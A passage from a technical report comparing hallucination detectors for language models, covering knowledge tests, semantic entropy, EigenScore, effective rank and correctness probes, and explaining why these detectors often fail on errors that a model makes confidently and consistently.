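| High certainty | certainty misalignment | uninformed guess |
| Low certainty | hesitation | informed hedging |

Simhi and colleagues use the same six-answer test. They count a fact as known if all six answers are correct and as unknown if none are, and they set aside the 3% to 5% of questions in between. They also use milder prompts, including plain requests for help and instructions to be accurate. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be truthful. Models made such errors on about 4% to 14% of the questions they knew the answers to, depending on the model, prompt and question set.

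Models made 9% to 43% of these errors with high certainty. The share depends heavily on how certainty is measured. For Mistral on Natural Questions, it was 40% by first-token probability, 42% by the probability gap between the two most likely tokens and 20% by semantic entropy. The range covers only errors that a changed prompt produced on questions the model could otherwise answer, so it isn't the share of confident errors among all of a model's errors. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that errors arising without such prompting may have different properties.

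Steering provides a check on the knowledge test. It adds the difference between the average activations for correct answers and for errors to the model's activations as it answers. This correction contains no outside facts, so it should help only where the model already has the right answer. On TriviaQA, steering fixed 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions but only 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. This supports the split between the two groups, but it is weak evidence about any single question because steering failed on about four in five of the errors it should have been able to fix.

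Kim and colleagues use a much looser test of knowledge. They ask each question in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and decoding settings, and count the model as knowing the answer if it is correct even once. They call an error a "semantic illusion" if the model answers correctly in some version and a "confabulation" if it answers correctly in none, provided that the model never expresses doubt. Ten paraphrases give nearly the same labels as 30 (kappa about 0.8).

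The looser test may count lucky guesses as knowledge. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly, and Llama only 13%. A model with a 1% chance of guessing right on each of 30 independent tries would succeed at least once 26% of the time. Adding more versions of a question can turn confabulations into semantic illusions but not the reverse, so Kim and colleagues treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on how often the knowledge is inaccessible.

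These differences matter when comparing results, because the two groups study nearly separate sets of errors under similar names. A question that passes the six-answer test is very unlikely to appear among Liew and colleagues' errors, since the model reliably answers the plain question correctly and the question would be counted among their confident correct answers. "Oracle" would most likely be an uninformed guess, which Simhi and colleagues leave out of their study of confident errors. A probe might do better on CHOKE errors, where the right answer is still somewhere in the model, than on errors like "Oracle", where it may not be.

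A comparison of detectors on errors like "Oracle" does not need the knowledge test, which would remove the cases of interest. The test is still useful for sorting the errors afterwards, because a detector may catch one kind and miss the other.

### What to report

Readers need the number of confident errors and confident correct answers as well as the size of the original question set. Even if the original set was large, a subset with 36 errors has too few to distinguish detectors that perform similarly. Readers also need the base rate of errors before and after filtering, because filtering for confidence removes a larger share of the errors than of the correct answers. In the invented example, the base rate fell from 33% to 18% with five samples.

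Researchers should state the measure, the cut-off, the number of samples, the temperature, the method of grouping answers by meaning and how many samples may differ from the main answer, so that others can apply the same threshold. Those who filter by agreement should also report the main answer's probability, which requires nothing extra with an open-weight model. They should not reuse the filtering samples to compute semantic entropy, because a strict filter would force that score to zero.

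No single cut-off is correct, so it is best to repeat the test at several, such as five, ten and twenty matching samples. If a detector's lead over semantic entropy holds or grows as the filter tightens, the detector is probably measuring something other than confidence. *HACK* provides a similar check across three certainty measures, with a strict set of errors that all three classify as certain and a broader set that at least one classifies as certain.

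Researchers have to rebuild both the labels and the subset of confident errors for every model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

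## Running the output-entropy detectors

Output-entropy detectors are the usual baselines because they are easy to run and, with one exception, need no labelled answers. But papers use the same names for different formulas. The differences matter most on confident errors, where some versions give every answer the same score.

### Scores from token probabilities

The main answer's own probability already makes a detector. For an answer s with N tokens to a question x, the sequence log-probability adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

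log P(s | x) = Σᵢ log P(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x)

Researchers flip the sign so that less probable answers score higher. Long answers have low probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, and perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · log P(s | x))

Suppose a model answers "Henry VIII" with token probabilities of 0.97 and 0.55. The whole answer has a probability of 0.53 and a perplexity of 1.37. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.53 has the same sequence log-probability but a perplexity of 1.87. "Henry VIII" therefore looks safer by perplexity, which averages the log-probability of the doubtful second token with that of the high-probability first token.

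Length-normalised entropy applies the same averaging to M sampled answers instead of the main answer:

−(1/M) Σₘ (1/Nₘ) · log P(sₘ | x)

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call this kind of score naive entropy because it treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. They also concede that length normalisation has little theoretical justification. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, use the name "length-normalised entropy" for a different score, which they list as needing only one answer. In their reported results for two models, its AUROC equals that of perplexity to three decimals on all eight question sets, so the two names seem to refer to the same baseline.

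### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy ignores differences in wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the method, which has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. An entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, compares each new answer with one member of each existing group. The answer joins a group if each implies the other, and otherwise starts a new one. Each text includes the question, since "Paris" alone implies nothing.
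3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c, then compute the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ_c P(c | x) · log P(c | x)

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

Discrete semantic entropy replaces each group's probability with its share of the samples, so it works on any chatbot that returns text. If ten samples split 6, 3 and 1, the score is

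−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural. If all ten samples mean the same thing, they form one group with a share of 1, and the score is −1 · ln 1 = 0.

The version with probabilities has two forms. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues estimated it as the plain average of −log P(c | x) over the groups, without rescaling the group probabilities to add up to 1. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues rescaled them and weighted each group by its probability. With group probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the older formula gives 1.34 and the newer one 0.90. When all the samples fall into one group, the newer formula always gives zero, while the older one gives −log P(c | x), which is above zero unless the model is completely certain.

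### P(True)

P(True) has the model judge its own answer. The model first samples several answers. A new prompt then lists them, repeats the main answer and gives two options for labeling it, (a) true or (b) false. The probability the model assigns to "a" is its confidence, and the detector's score is one minus that probability.

For P(True), Farquhar and colleagues put up to 20 solved examples in the prompt, each with a proposed answer labelled right or wrong. P(True) therefore needs labelled data, unlike the other detectors in this section, and a comparison should take those examples from questions outside the test set.

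Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for naive entropy. The models answered in full sentences, which favours a method that ignores wording. When answers are only a word or two long, semantic entropy's lead over token probabilities can disappear, as the results for first-token confidence below show.

### Settings that change the scores

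Ten samples is the common choice. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 are often enough, although semantic entropy's lead over length-normalised entropy kept growing as they added samples. Kossen and colleagues estimate that sampling takes five to ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

A lower temperature makes more answers unanimous, as it does in the filters for confident errors. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC on TriviaQA at a temperature of 0.5, whereas Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1 and found the method fairly insensitive to such details. Both groups evaluated performance on all errors together, but on confident errors a low temperature produces more tied scores.

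Nucleus sampling, a less visible setting, keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen total. Farquhar and colleagues set the total at 0.9. If "Oracle" had a probability of 0.95, it would be the only token left, and every sample would agree. Any single-token answer with a probability of 0.9 or more therefore gets a semantic entropy of exactly zero, however many samples the researcher draws. Researchers testing confident errors should turn this setting off, both for the detector and for any filter based on agreement.

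The entailment model determines which answers count as the same. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a small model trained for the task, and it matched their own labels on 92.7% of TriviaQA pairs. Farquhar and colleagues preferred GPT-3.5, but it could still be too strict. For example, a model answered either "1998" or "1 October 1998" when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. These answers were put in separate groups, so a correct and consistent answer looked uncertain.

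A loose grouping has the opposite effect. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions. The answers were unanimous on 40% of the questions when grouped by shared pairs of letters, and on 79% when grouped by embedding similarity. Some of the extra agreement may be false, since conflicting answers, such as two different names, can have similar embeddings.

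Instruction training can also make a model give unanimous answers more often, but the effect varies greatly between models. On the first 200 of those questions, Qwen3-14B gave unanimous answers to 1% before instruction training and 28.5% after it. The instruction-trained version of Mistral-7B gave unanimous answers to 1%.

### Why unanimous answers tie

Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. Its answer to the first is always "Oracle", which is false and has a probability of 0.87, and its answer to the second is always "troposphere", which is true and has a probability of 0.95. For simplicity, we treat each answer as one token.

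| Detector | "Oracle" (false) | "troposphere" (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Semantic entropy, 2023 formula | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Semantic entropy, 2024 formula | 0 | 0 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0 | 0 |

The last two detectors score every unanimous answer zero, whether it is right or wrong. Unanimous errors therefore always tie with unanimous correct answers, so the AUROC between them is 0.5. Moving the cut-off doesn't help, because any cut-off that catches one unanimous error also flags every unanimous correct answer. The first three detectors rank the two answers, but only by the model's confidence. If the probabilities were swapped, they would rank the true answer as the more likely error.

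*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic entropy on two models' answers to TriviaQA and a set of Chinese questions. Semantic entropy gives all unanimous answers the same score, so its AUROC among them was exactly 0.500 in all four tests. The results also imply that between 14% and 44% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

The overall AUROC can be good despite this, as in the six-answer example used to explain the measure. A comparison should therefore state how many errors and how many correct answers score zero.

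### What semantic entropy was meant to catch

Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to detect "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. They do not present semantic entropy as a detector of confident errors, and they explicitly exclude errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from its training data. Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

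The reported AUROCs for semantic entropy count consistent errors as errors, so they probably understate how well the method catches confabulations. A poor score on confident errors confirms the method's stated limit and doesn't refute the reported result. Semantic entropy still belongs in the comparison because any detector meant for confident errors should at least beat it on those errors.

### Evidence from other kinds of error

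*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts errors by whether the samples agree and whether the tokens have high probability. Detectors based on agreement should catch errors that vary between samples, and detectors based on token probability should catch errors with low-probability tokens. Neither should catch errors that are both consistent and probable, which Chauhan calls "entrenched" and this report calls "confident". According to Chauhan, only a judge model with different training can detect these.

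Chauhan tested 15 detectors from three families (agreement, token probability and LLM judges without a reference answer) on 500 questions that have no answer. GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Gemini-2.5-Flash made up an answer 88% to 93% of the time. On GPT-4o's responses, 13 of the 15 detectors had an AUROC below 0.5. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.331, compared with 0.675 on TriviaQA. Weighted combinations of the detectors had AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.61 across the three models.

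The experiment does not fully support Chauhan's description of this as a universal blind spot that follows "by construction" from confident, repeated fabrications. The correct response to an unanswerable question is to decline, so the test mostly measures whether a detector can tell fabrications from refusals. GPT-4o gave only about 47 responses that did not count as fabrications. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the detector that Chauhan used to sort responses by agreement gave every response the same value, so the sorting is not evidence that these models' samples agreed. For Llama, 35% of the responses fell into the two categories where samples disagree.

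The TriviaQA results are more relevant to confident factual errors. The best detector in each family scored 0.79 to 0.84 on Llama-3-8B but only 0.63 to 0.68 on GPT-4o and Gemini. Chauhan attributes the drop to a larger share of entrenched errors in stronger models. This explanation is consistent with the counts by Tan and colleagues on models of different sizes.

*The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) divides hallucinations into "extrinsic" ones, which come from missing or badly recalled knowledge, and "intrinsic" ones, which contradict or go beyond a passage in the prompt. Semantic entropy was the best method on the paper's extrinsic tests, which covered Wikipedia facts and invented entities, but it did poorly on the intrinsic tests. When passages contradicted themselves, its AUROC for Qwen-2.5-7B was 0.469, and perplexity (0.504) and length-normalised entropy (0.505)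 were also close to chance. A detector based on the model's attention to earlier text reached 0.72.

This supports the general point that output-entropy detectors fail when a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. But it isn't direct evidence about errors like "Oracle", which are extrinsic, the class where semantic entropy did best. Hajji and colleagues didn't separate confident extrinsic errors from uncertain ones, so the same ties could occur for the confident ones despite the good average.

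### Repairs that use one answer

Several newer detectors avoid the ties by going back to the probabilities of a single answer. They use token entropy, which measures the spread over the whole vocabulary at one position:

h = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

For the teletext probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, h is 0.44 nats.

Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows*, use only the first token that carries content. They take the 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1 and compute

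first-token confidence = 1 − h / log 100

For the teletext example, first-token confidence is 1 − 0.44/4.61 = 0.90. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on PopQA and TriviaQA, this score had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning among ten samples. It also required about one eleventh as much generation. Adding the agreement score to first-token confidence raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average, so the two largely measure the same thing.

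The Calibrated Entropy Score, from Villani and colleagues, uses both the average and the highest token entropy in the answer. It first collects the token entropies of reference answers, either known to be correct or simply unlabelled. F(z) is the share of those entropies that are no higher than z, and the score is

CES = √(F(mean h) · F(max h))

If 80% of the reference entropies lie below an answer's mean token entropy and 95% below its maximum, the score is √(0.80 × 0.95) = 0.87. Including the maximum keeps a single high-entropy token from being averaged away, which helps with answers like "Henry VIII". In a one-token answer the mean and maximum are the same, so the score reduces to F(h) and ranks answers as token entropy does. On Llama-3-8B's answers to TriviaQA, the unlabelled version had an AUROC of 0.719, against 0.727 for perplexity and 0.703 for semantic entropy. On GPT-4o-mini's answers,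 it had 0.636, against 0.622 for perplexity and 0.555 for semantic entropy. Villani and colleagues computed these AUROCs on the same answers that supplied the reference entropies.

Both detectors give unanimous answers different scores, but the differences reflect only the model's remaining uncertainty. More samples would reveal much the same uncertainty, so these methods mainly save computation. Gabriel and Wang do not expect first-token confidence to identify high-confidence falsehoods reliably. Villani and colleagues acknowledge that no entropy test works when an error's entropies look like those of a correct answer. They also acknowledge that their score works less well on answers shorter than ten tokens, which includes most answers in this kind of test.

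Liu found that token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603 on the TruthfulQA questions where Qwen3-14B's ten samples agreed. This is better than semantic entropy's 0.500 but too weak to be useful alone. The labels came from a 3-billion-parameter judge that agreed only moderately with the reference answers (kappa 0.49). In Liu's other tests of the same model, token entropy scored between 0.49 and 0.60 on TruthfulQA as a whole.

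Kossen and colleagues train probes to predict semantic entropy from a hidden state. These probes also reduce computation, but a perfect probe would reproduce the ties between semantic entropy scores.

### Logits before normalisation

The softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 15, 13 and 11, so a detector that uses only probabilities can't distinguish them. Semantic Energy, the method of Ma and colleagues, uses that level. It groups the samples by meaning as before, then scores each group by the negative of the average logit of its chosen tokens. If the model chose the top token in both cases above, the scores are −5 and −15, and the first answer counts as less reliable. The idea is that a model produces larger logits on material that appeared often in its training data.

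On unanimous answers, Semantic Energy had AUROCs of 0.589 to 0.667 in the four tests where semantic entropy had 0.500. Raw logits contain information that probabilities lack, but the experiment doesn't show that this information produced the gain. A chosen token's logit tends to be higher when its probability is higher, so the gain could have come from information that probabilities also carry. Ma and colleagues compared Semantic Energy only with semantic entropy. Comparing it with perplexity on the same answers would show whether the logit level contributes anything.

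The overall level of the logits may also be an unreliable measure of knowledge. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the training loss unchanged, so the loss does not determine the level. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits behave like energies only because of side effects of weight initialization and regularization. The method also needs the raw logits, so it can't be used with a service that returns only probabilities.

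### Asking a second model

If one model repeatedly answers "Oracle" and a second answers "Ceefax", their disagreement exposes an error that more samples from the first model would not reveal. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) measures whether the two models' answers imply each other and combines this with agreement among the first model's own samples. The combination improved detection even when the second model was weaker.

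The benefit depends on the two models making different errors. Suppose the second model repeats 10% of the first model's unanimous errors and disagrees with 30% of its unanimous correct answers. Disagreement alone then has an AUROC of (0.90 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.80. If the second model repeated half of the errors instead, the AUROC would fall to 0.60. The low overlap that Tan and colleagues found between Qwen and Llama is encouraging, but models probably share popular misconceptions more often.

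A stronger second model may help simply because it knows more facts. In Chauhan's tests on TriviaQA, GPT-4o judged Llama-3-8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.810 for the best agreement score. On GPT-4o's own answers, the best judge reached only 0.651, slightly below P(True). These figures cover all errors, so the gain on confident errors could be larger or smaller.

The usual way to save money on a second model misses confident errors. *Verify when Uncertain* describes a two-stage method that consults the second model only when agreement among the first model's samples is in a middle range, so a unanimous error is never checked. To catch these errors, a system would have to send every unanimous answer to the second model, which would be most answers if the first model usually agrees with itself.

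## Running the hidden-representation detectors

Some hidden-state detectors measure how far apart the hidden states of several sampled answers are, which requires no labels. Others are probes trained on labelled examples. Papers often group both under "internal states", but they behave differently on confident errors. When every sample is the same, there is no spread to measure, but a probe can still work because it needs only one answer.

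### EigenScore

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, introduced EigenScore as a replacement for comparing answers as text. It has four steps:

1. Sample K answers to the question. Chen and colleagues use ten, at temperature 0.5.
2. Take the hidden state of each answer's last token in the middle layer.
3. Compute the covariance between every pair of these hidden states, which gives a K × K matrix C.
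4. Add a small number α (0.001) to each entry on the diagonal, find the eigenvalues λ of the result, and average their logarithms:

EigenScore = (1/K) · log det(C + αI) = (1/K) Σᵢ log λᵢ

If the hidden states all point the same way, one eigenvalue is large and the rest are close to zero. If the answers differ in meaning, more eigenvalues are large and the score rises. Adding α keeps the logarithms finite.

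A hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point. Ten copies of the same answer to the same question therefore have ten identical hidden states, and looking inside the model reveals no disagreement that the text lacks. Chen and colleagues print an example from LLaMA-7B, which was asked who had won the most Stanley Cups, ice hockey's championship trophy. All ten samples said the Detroit Red Wings, but the right answer is the Montreal Canadiens. One eigenvalue was 5.235 and the other nine were 0.001. With logarithms to base 10, which fit the printed scores, this gives

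(0.72 − 9 × 3) / 10 = −2.63

The model also answered "electors" every time when asked what the princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor were called. That answer is correct, and its score is also −2.63. Both scores are far below the cut-off of −1.74, so the detector accepts both answers.

When the ten answers are unanimous, the covariance still has one nonzero eigenvalue because the formula centres each hidden state on the mean of its own numbers. If the formula subtracted the average of the ten hidden states instead, the covariance would be zero and every unanimous question would score exactly −3. The remaining eigenvalue depends on the size of the shared hidden state, but increasing this eigenvalue by 26% raises the score by only 0.01.

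Differences in wording affect the score more. For a question about goods that can replace other goods, every sample was either "substitute" or "a substitute", both correct, and the score was −2.40. EigenScore therefore ranked this correct answer as more suspect than the Red Wings answer.

The low sampling temperature in *INSIDE* also makes unanimous answers more common, so more questions end up at the floor.

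Chen and colleagues proposed feature clipping to address this problem. They noticed that the model's penultimate layer produces some extreme activations, which they suspect cause overconfident answers. As the model generates, they truncate any activation in the top or bottom 0.2% of recent values for that position in the hidden state. This is meant to make the samples vary more when the model has no good basis for its answer. Clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC for LLaMA-7B from 0.759 to 0.765 on Natural Questions and from 0.793 to 0.804 on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages. These small gains are measured over all errors, and they don't report how many unanimous errors clipping exposed.

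EigenScore and semantic entropy seem to capture much the same thing. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs many detectors on the same answers, averaged results over eight question-answering sets for four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. EigenScore's AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.64, within 0.015 of semantic entropy's on every model. Several of the sets supply a passage or a list of options, so this is only partly a test of memory.

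### Effective rank

Effective rank estimates how many distinct directions a set of hidden states covers. Wang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, put the last-token hidden states of ten answers side by side as the columns of a matrix. They compute the matrix's singular values σ, which measure how far it extends in each direction, and turn them into shares that add up to 1:

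pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Suppose nine of the ten hidden states are identical and the tenth has the same length but is at right angles to them. The singular values are 3 and 1, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the effective rank is 1.75. If all ten are identical, one singular value has a share of 1, so the effective rank is exactly 1 whatever the answer, which is an even stricter tie than with EigenScore.

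The method can also include several layers, which changes this result. If the researcher takes five layers from each of ten identical answers, the matrix has five different columns, each repeated ten times. This repetition multiplies all the singular values by the same factor, so their shares don't change and the effective rank is the same as for one answer's five hidden states. The effective rank can therefore differ between "Oracle" and "troposphere", but it now measures how much the hidden state changes from layer to layer rather than disagreement between answers.

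Wang and colleagues tested a similar quantity on Llama-2-7B. They computed the effective rank of every three consecutive layers within a single answer and averaged the results. The average was about 1.9 for nearly every answer, and its AUROC was only about 0.57. Their main method uses only the middle layer. With ten samples, adding four more layers lowered its average AUROC from 0.764 to 0.760. Using several layers avoids the exact tie in principle, but there is little sign that it helps.

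In the paper's temperature test on Mistral-7B, the best version of effective rank had an average AUROC of 0.777 at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, but only 0.677 at 0.1, where samples are more alike. P(True), in which the model judges its own answer, scored 0.703 at that temperature. These figures rely on ROUGE-L labels, which can distort scores for effective rank in particular. The paper also acknowledges that a model can be wrong with low uncertainty when its knowledge is systematically incorrect or outdated.

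### Spread within a single answer

Some label-free detectors compare the tokens within one answer, so agreement between samples doesn't force their scores to tie. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one, LLM-Check, which applies a calculation like EigenScore's to the hidden states of all the tokens in one response. A one-word answer gives it very few hidden states to compare. If "Oracle" is a single token, there is only one hidden state, so there is no spread to measure.

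*D-Score* (2026) also uses the singular values of hidden states from a single pass through the model. It defines a hallucination as an unsupported claim that the model has low internal belief is true. This definition would exclude false answers that the model represents as true, so a good score on a test based on it wouldn't show that the method catches confident errors.

### Training a correctness probe

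A correctness probe is usually a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in a hidden state h by a learned weight w, adds a constant b and converts the total into a probability of error:

P(error) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

A linear probe on one Llama-3-8B hidden state has 4,096 weights and one constant. To train it, the researcher has the model answer a set of training questions, labels the answers, and saves the hidden states. The researcher then fits one probe for each candidate layer and token, chooses the best on a separate validation set, and only then scores the test questions.

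The choice of token makes a large difference when answers are long. Orgad, Toker and colleagues report in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) that earlier researchers mostly used the final token. Kadavath and co-authors (2022) did this with answers the model had generated, while Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used text from other sources. Training on text from other sources can teach a probe to recognise false statements in general, but it gives the probe no examples of the model's own errors.

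Orgad and colleagues let four models answer freely and compared probes at different token positions. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford", and changing it would change whether the response is correct. A second language model located the exact answer in each response. The table gives the AUROCs on TriviaQA for two of the models.

| Token used by the probe | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
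|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Last but one generated token | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Last generated token | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The signal is strongest at the answer itself. The gain from probing there instead of at the last token should be smaller for answers of one or two words, where the last token is usually part of the answer or comes just after it. In the top row, a probe at the end of the question, before the model has produced a word, does better on Mistral's answers than one at the very end of the response. Much of what a probe uses may therefore concern the question and how well the model can answer it, so a comparison needs a question-only baseline.

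Orgad and colleagues found that middle and later layers usually work best. Chen and colleagues got their worst EigenScore results from the earliest and last layers. No layer is best for every model, so researchers should choose the layer using validation data, never the test set.

### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen and colleagues use the same type of classifier with a different label. For each training question, they generate a greedy answer and save a hidden state from either just before the answer begins or near its end. They then sample ten more answers, compute their discrete semantic entropy, and label it "high" or "low", using the threshold that makes the values within each group as similar as possible. For entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 1.2 and 1.6, the threshold would fall between 0.3 and 1.2. The classifier learns to predict this label from the hidden state. Training requires no reference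 answers, and the trained classifier can score a new question without extra samples.

If the model always answers "Oracle" to one training question and "troposphere" to another, both examples get the label "low". The training loss then penalises the probe for giving them different scores. For a correctness probe, the first example is labelled "wrong" and the second "right", so training rewards any usable difference between their activations.

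If most of the errors in the training set are uncertain ones, a correctness probe can achieve a low loss just by recognising uncertainty. It will then miss the same confident errors as entropy. To learn signs of error other than uncertainty, the probe needs enough confident errors in its training set.

A semantic entropy probe can do better than semantic entropy itself. In *OpenHalDet*, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.81 on the question-answering sets for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.625 for semantic entropy. For Llama-3.2-3B, both scored 0.66. One likely reason for the gap on the 8B model is that the benchmark computes entropy from only five samples, which gives a coarse score with many ties, while the probe's output varies smoothly. This smoothing helps when the five samples agree by chance, but it shouldn't help with a true confident error, whose expected entropy is also low.

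Kossen and colleagues argue that entropy is a better training label than correctness because it describes the model's own state, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside the model and on noisy labelling. In their tests, probes trained on either label did about equally well on questions like those in training, with average scores within 0.03 of each other. On question sets left out of training, the semantic entropy probes scored 0.02 to 0.11 higher. Kossen and colleagues suggest that correctness probes may learn which topics the model is bad at, which doesn't help on different topics.

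### Transfer to other questions

A probe that detects truth in general should work on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but most of this transfer disappeared when they subtracted the score of a simple detector based on the lowest logit in the exact answer. The scoring was also generous, since they counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 on the grounds that the probe had found a reversed signal. Someone using the probe on unlabelled answers wouldn't know to reverse it.

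The detectors did transfer between some tasks that need similar skills, such as TriviaQA and a set of questions about film roles. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness and no universal one. This is mildly encouraging for short factual questions, because the training and test questions can require the same skill.

Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, tried to improve transfer by using every layer. They took the last token's hidden state at each layer, shrank it to 128 numbers, and fed the layers in order to a small transformer, the same type of network as the language model. The transformer learned which layers to weight for each answer. They trained and tested the probe on 20 pairs of question sets drawn from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and three sets of simple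 facts about cities, sports players and films.

On average, it did 15% to 45% better than semantic entropy probes, depending on the model. Compared with the best single-layer correctness probe, it ranged from 1.6% worse to 3.6% better. So ordinary correctness probes also transferred better than semantic entropy probes here, the opposite of what Kossen and colleagues found. The different question sets may explain this. The gap in favour of entropy was largest on BioASQ, a biomedical set with many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because they have few possible answers.

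The percentages also don't show how low the scores are. For LLaMA-7B, the cross-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.82 when trained and tested on TriviaQA, and 0.87 when trained and tested on Natural Questions. On the questions about cities, the same probes scored 0.57 and 0.56. Joining all the layers without the transformer gave 0.58 and 0.54. Naming a city's country tests factual recall, as TriviaQA does, so a probe can fail to transfer even between tasks that use the same skill.

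### Errors that resemble recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that probes detect whether a model is recalling something, regardless of whether it is true. A model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may use that link to say, correctly, that Obama studied in Chicago. It may also use it to say that he was born there, when he was born in Honolulu. The internal process is much the same in both cases.

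To test this, the researchers had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 statements such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They then blocked later tokens from using the subject's hidden states and measured how much the predicted next-token distribution changed. If this blocking changed the prediction more than it did for the average correct answer, they called the error "associated", because it depended on something the model had learned about that subject. The other errors, which they called "unassociated", are closer to generic guesses, such as a common city for a person the model has learned nothing about.

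They trained separate probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers, using 1,000 of each for training and 200 of each for testing. The table gives the average AUROCs.

| Detector | Associated errors, Llama | Associated errors, Mistral | Unassociated errors, Llama | Unassociated errors, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the subject's last token | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
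| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The bottom row shows that the associated errors were about as probable as the correct answers, even though they were not selected for high confidence. They are therefore a good stand-in for errors like "Oracle", which the model probably also produces from a strong but misleading link. On such errors, the probes lose most of their ability to distinguish wrong answers from correct ones, though they still do better than the answer's probability.

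Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's errors, so a random training set for a probe would contain about five unassociated errors for each associated one. A good average score could then depend almost entirely on the unassociated errors, which are easier to detect. The share of associated errors was higher for well-known subjects, which people probably ask about more often. It was about 29% in the group with the most Wikipedia page views.

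Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to decline questions it would get wrong. It declined 82% of new questions of the same kind after training on unassociated errors, but only 33% after training on associated errors. If associated errors had a clear internal mark of falsehood, training should have been able to use it.

### Whether a truth signal survives in confident errors

The best evidence for such a signal comes from choosing between answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used a correctness probe to pick one. On questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but gave the right one at least once, the probe raised accuracy over greedy decoding by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. The topic and difficulty of the question can't explain this gain, since all 30 answers share them, and the model's preference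 for an answer can't either, since it favours the wrong one. Part of the gain comes from how the questions were selected, because the model's usual answer to them is wrong by definition. Still, the result is hard to explain unless the activations contain some information about which answer is right.

This evidence doesn't extend to an error that the model repeats in all 30 samples, because the right answer, which the model may never have learned, isn't among the samples to choose from. Orgad and colleagues also trained a probe to identify questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Its AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.67 on four models, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for questions on which the model gave more than ten different answers. This suggests that repeated errors are much harder to detect from hidden states than scattered guesses.

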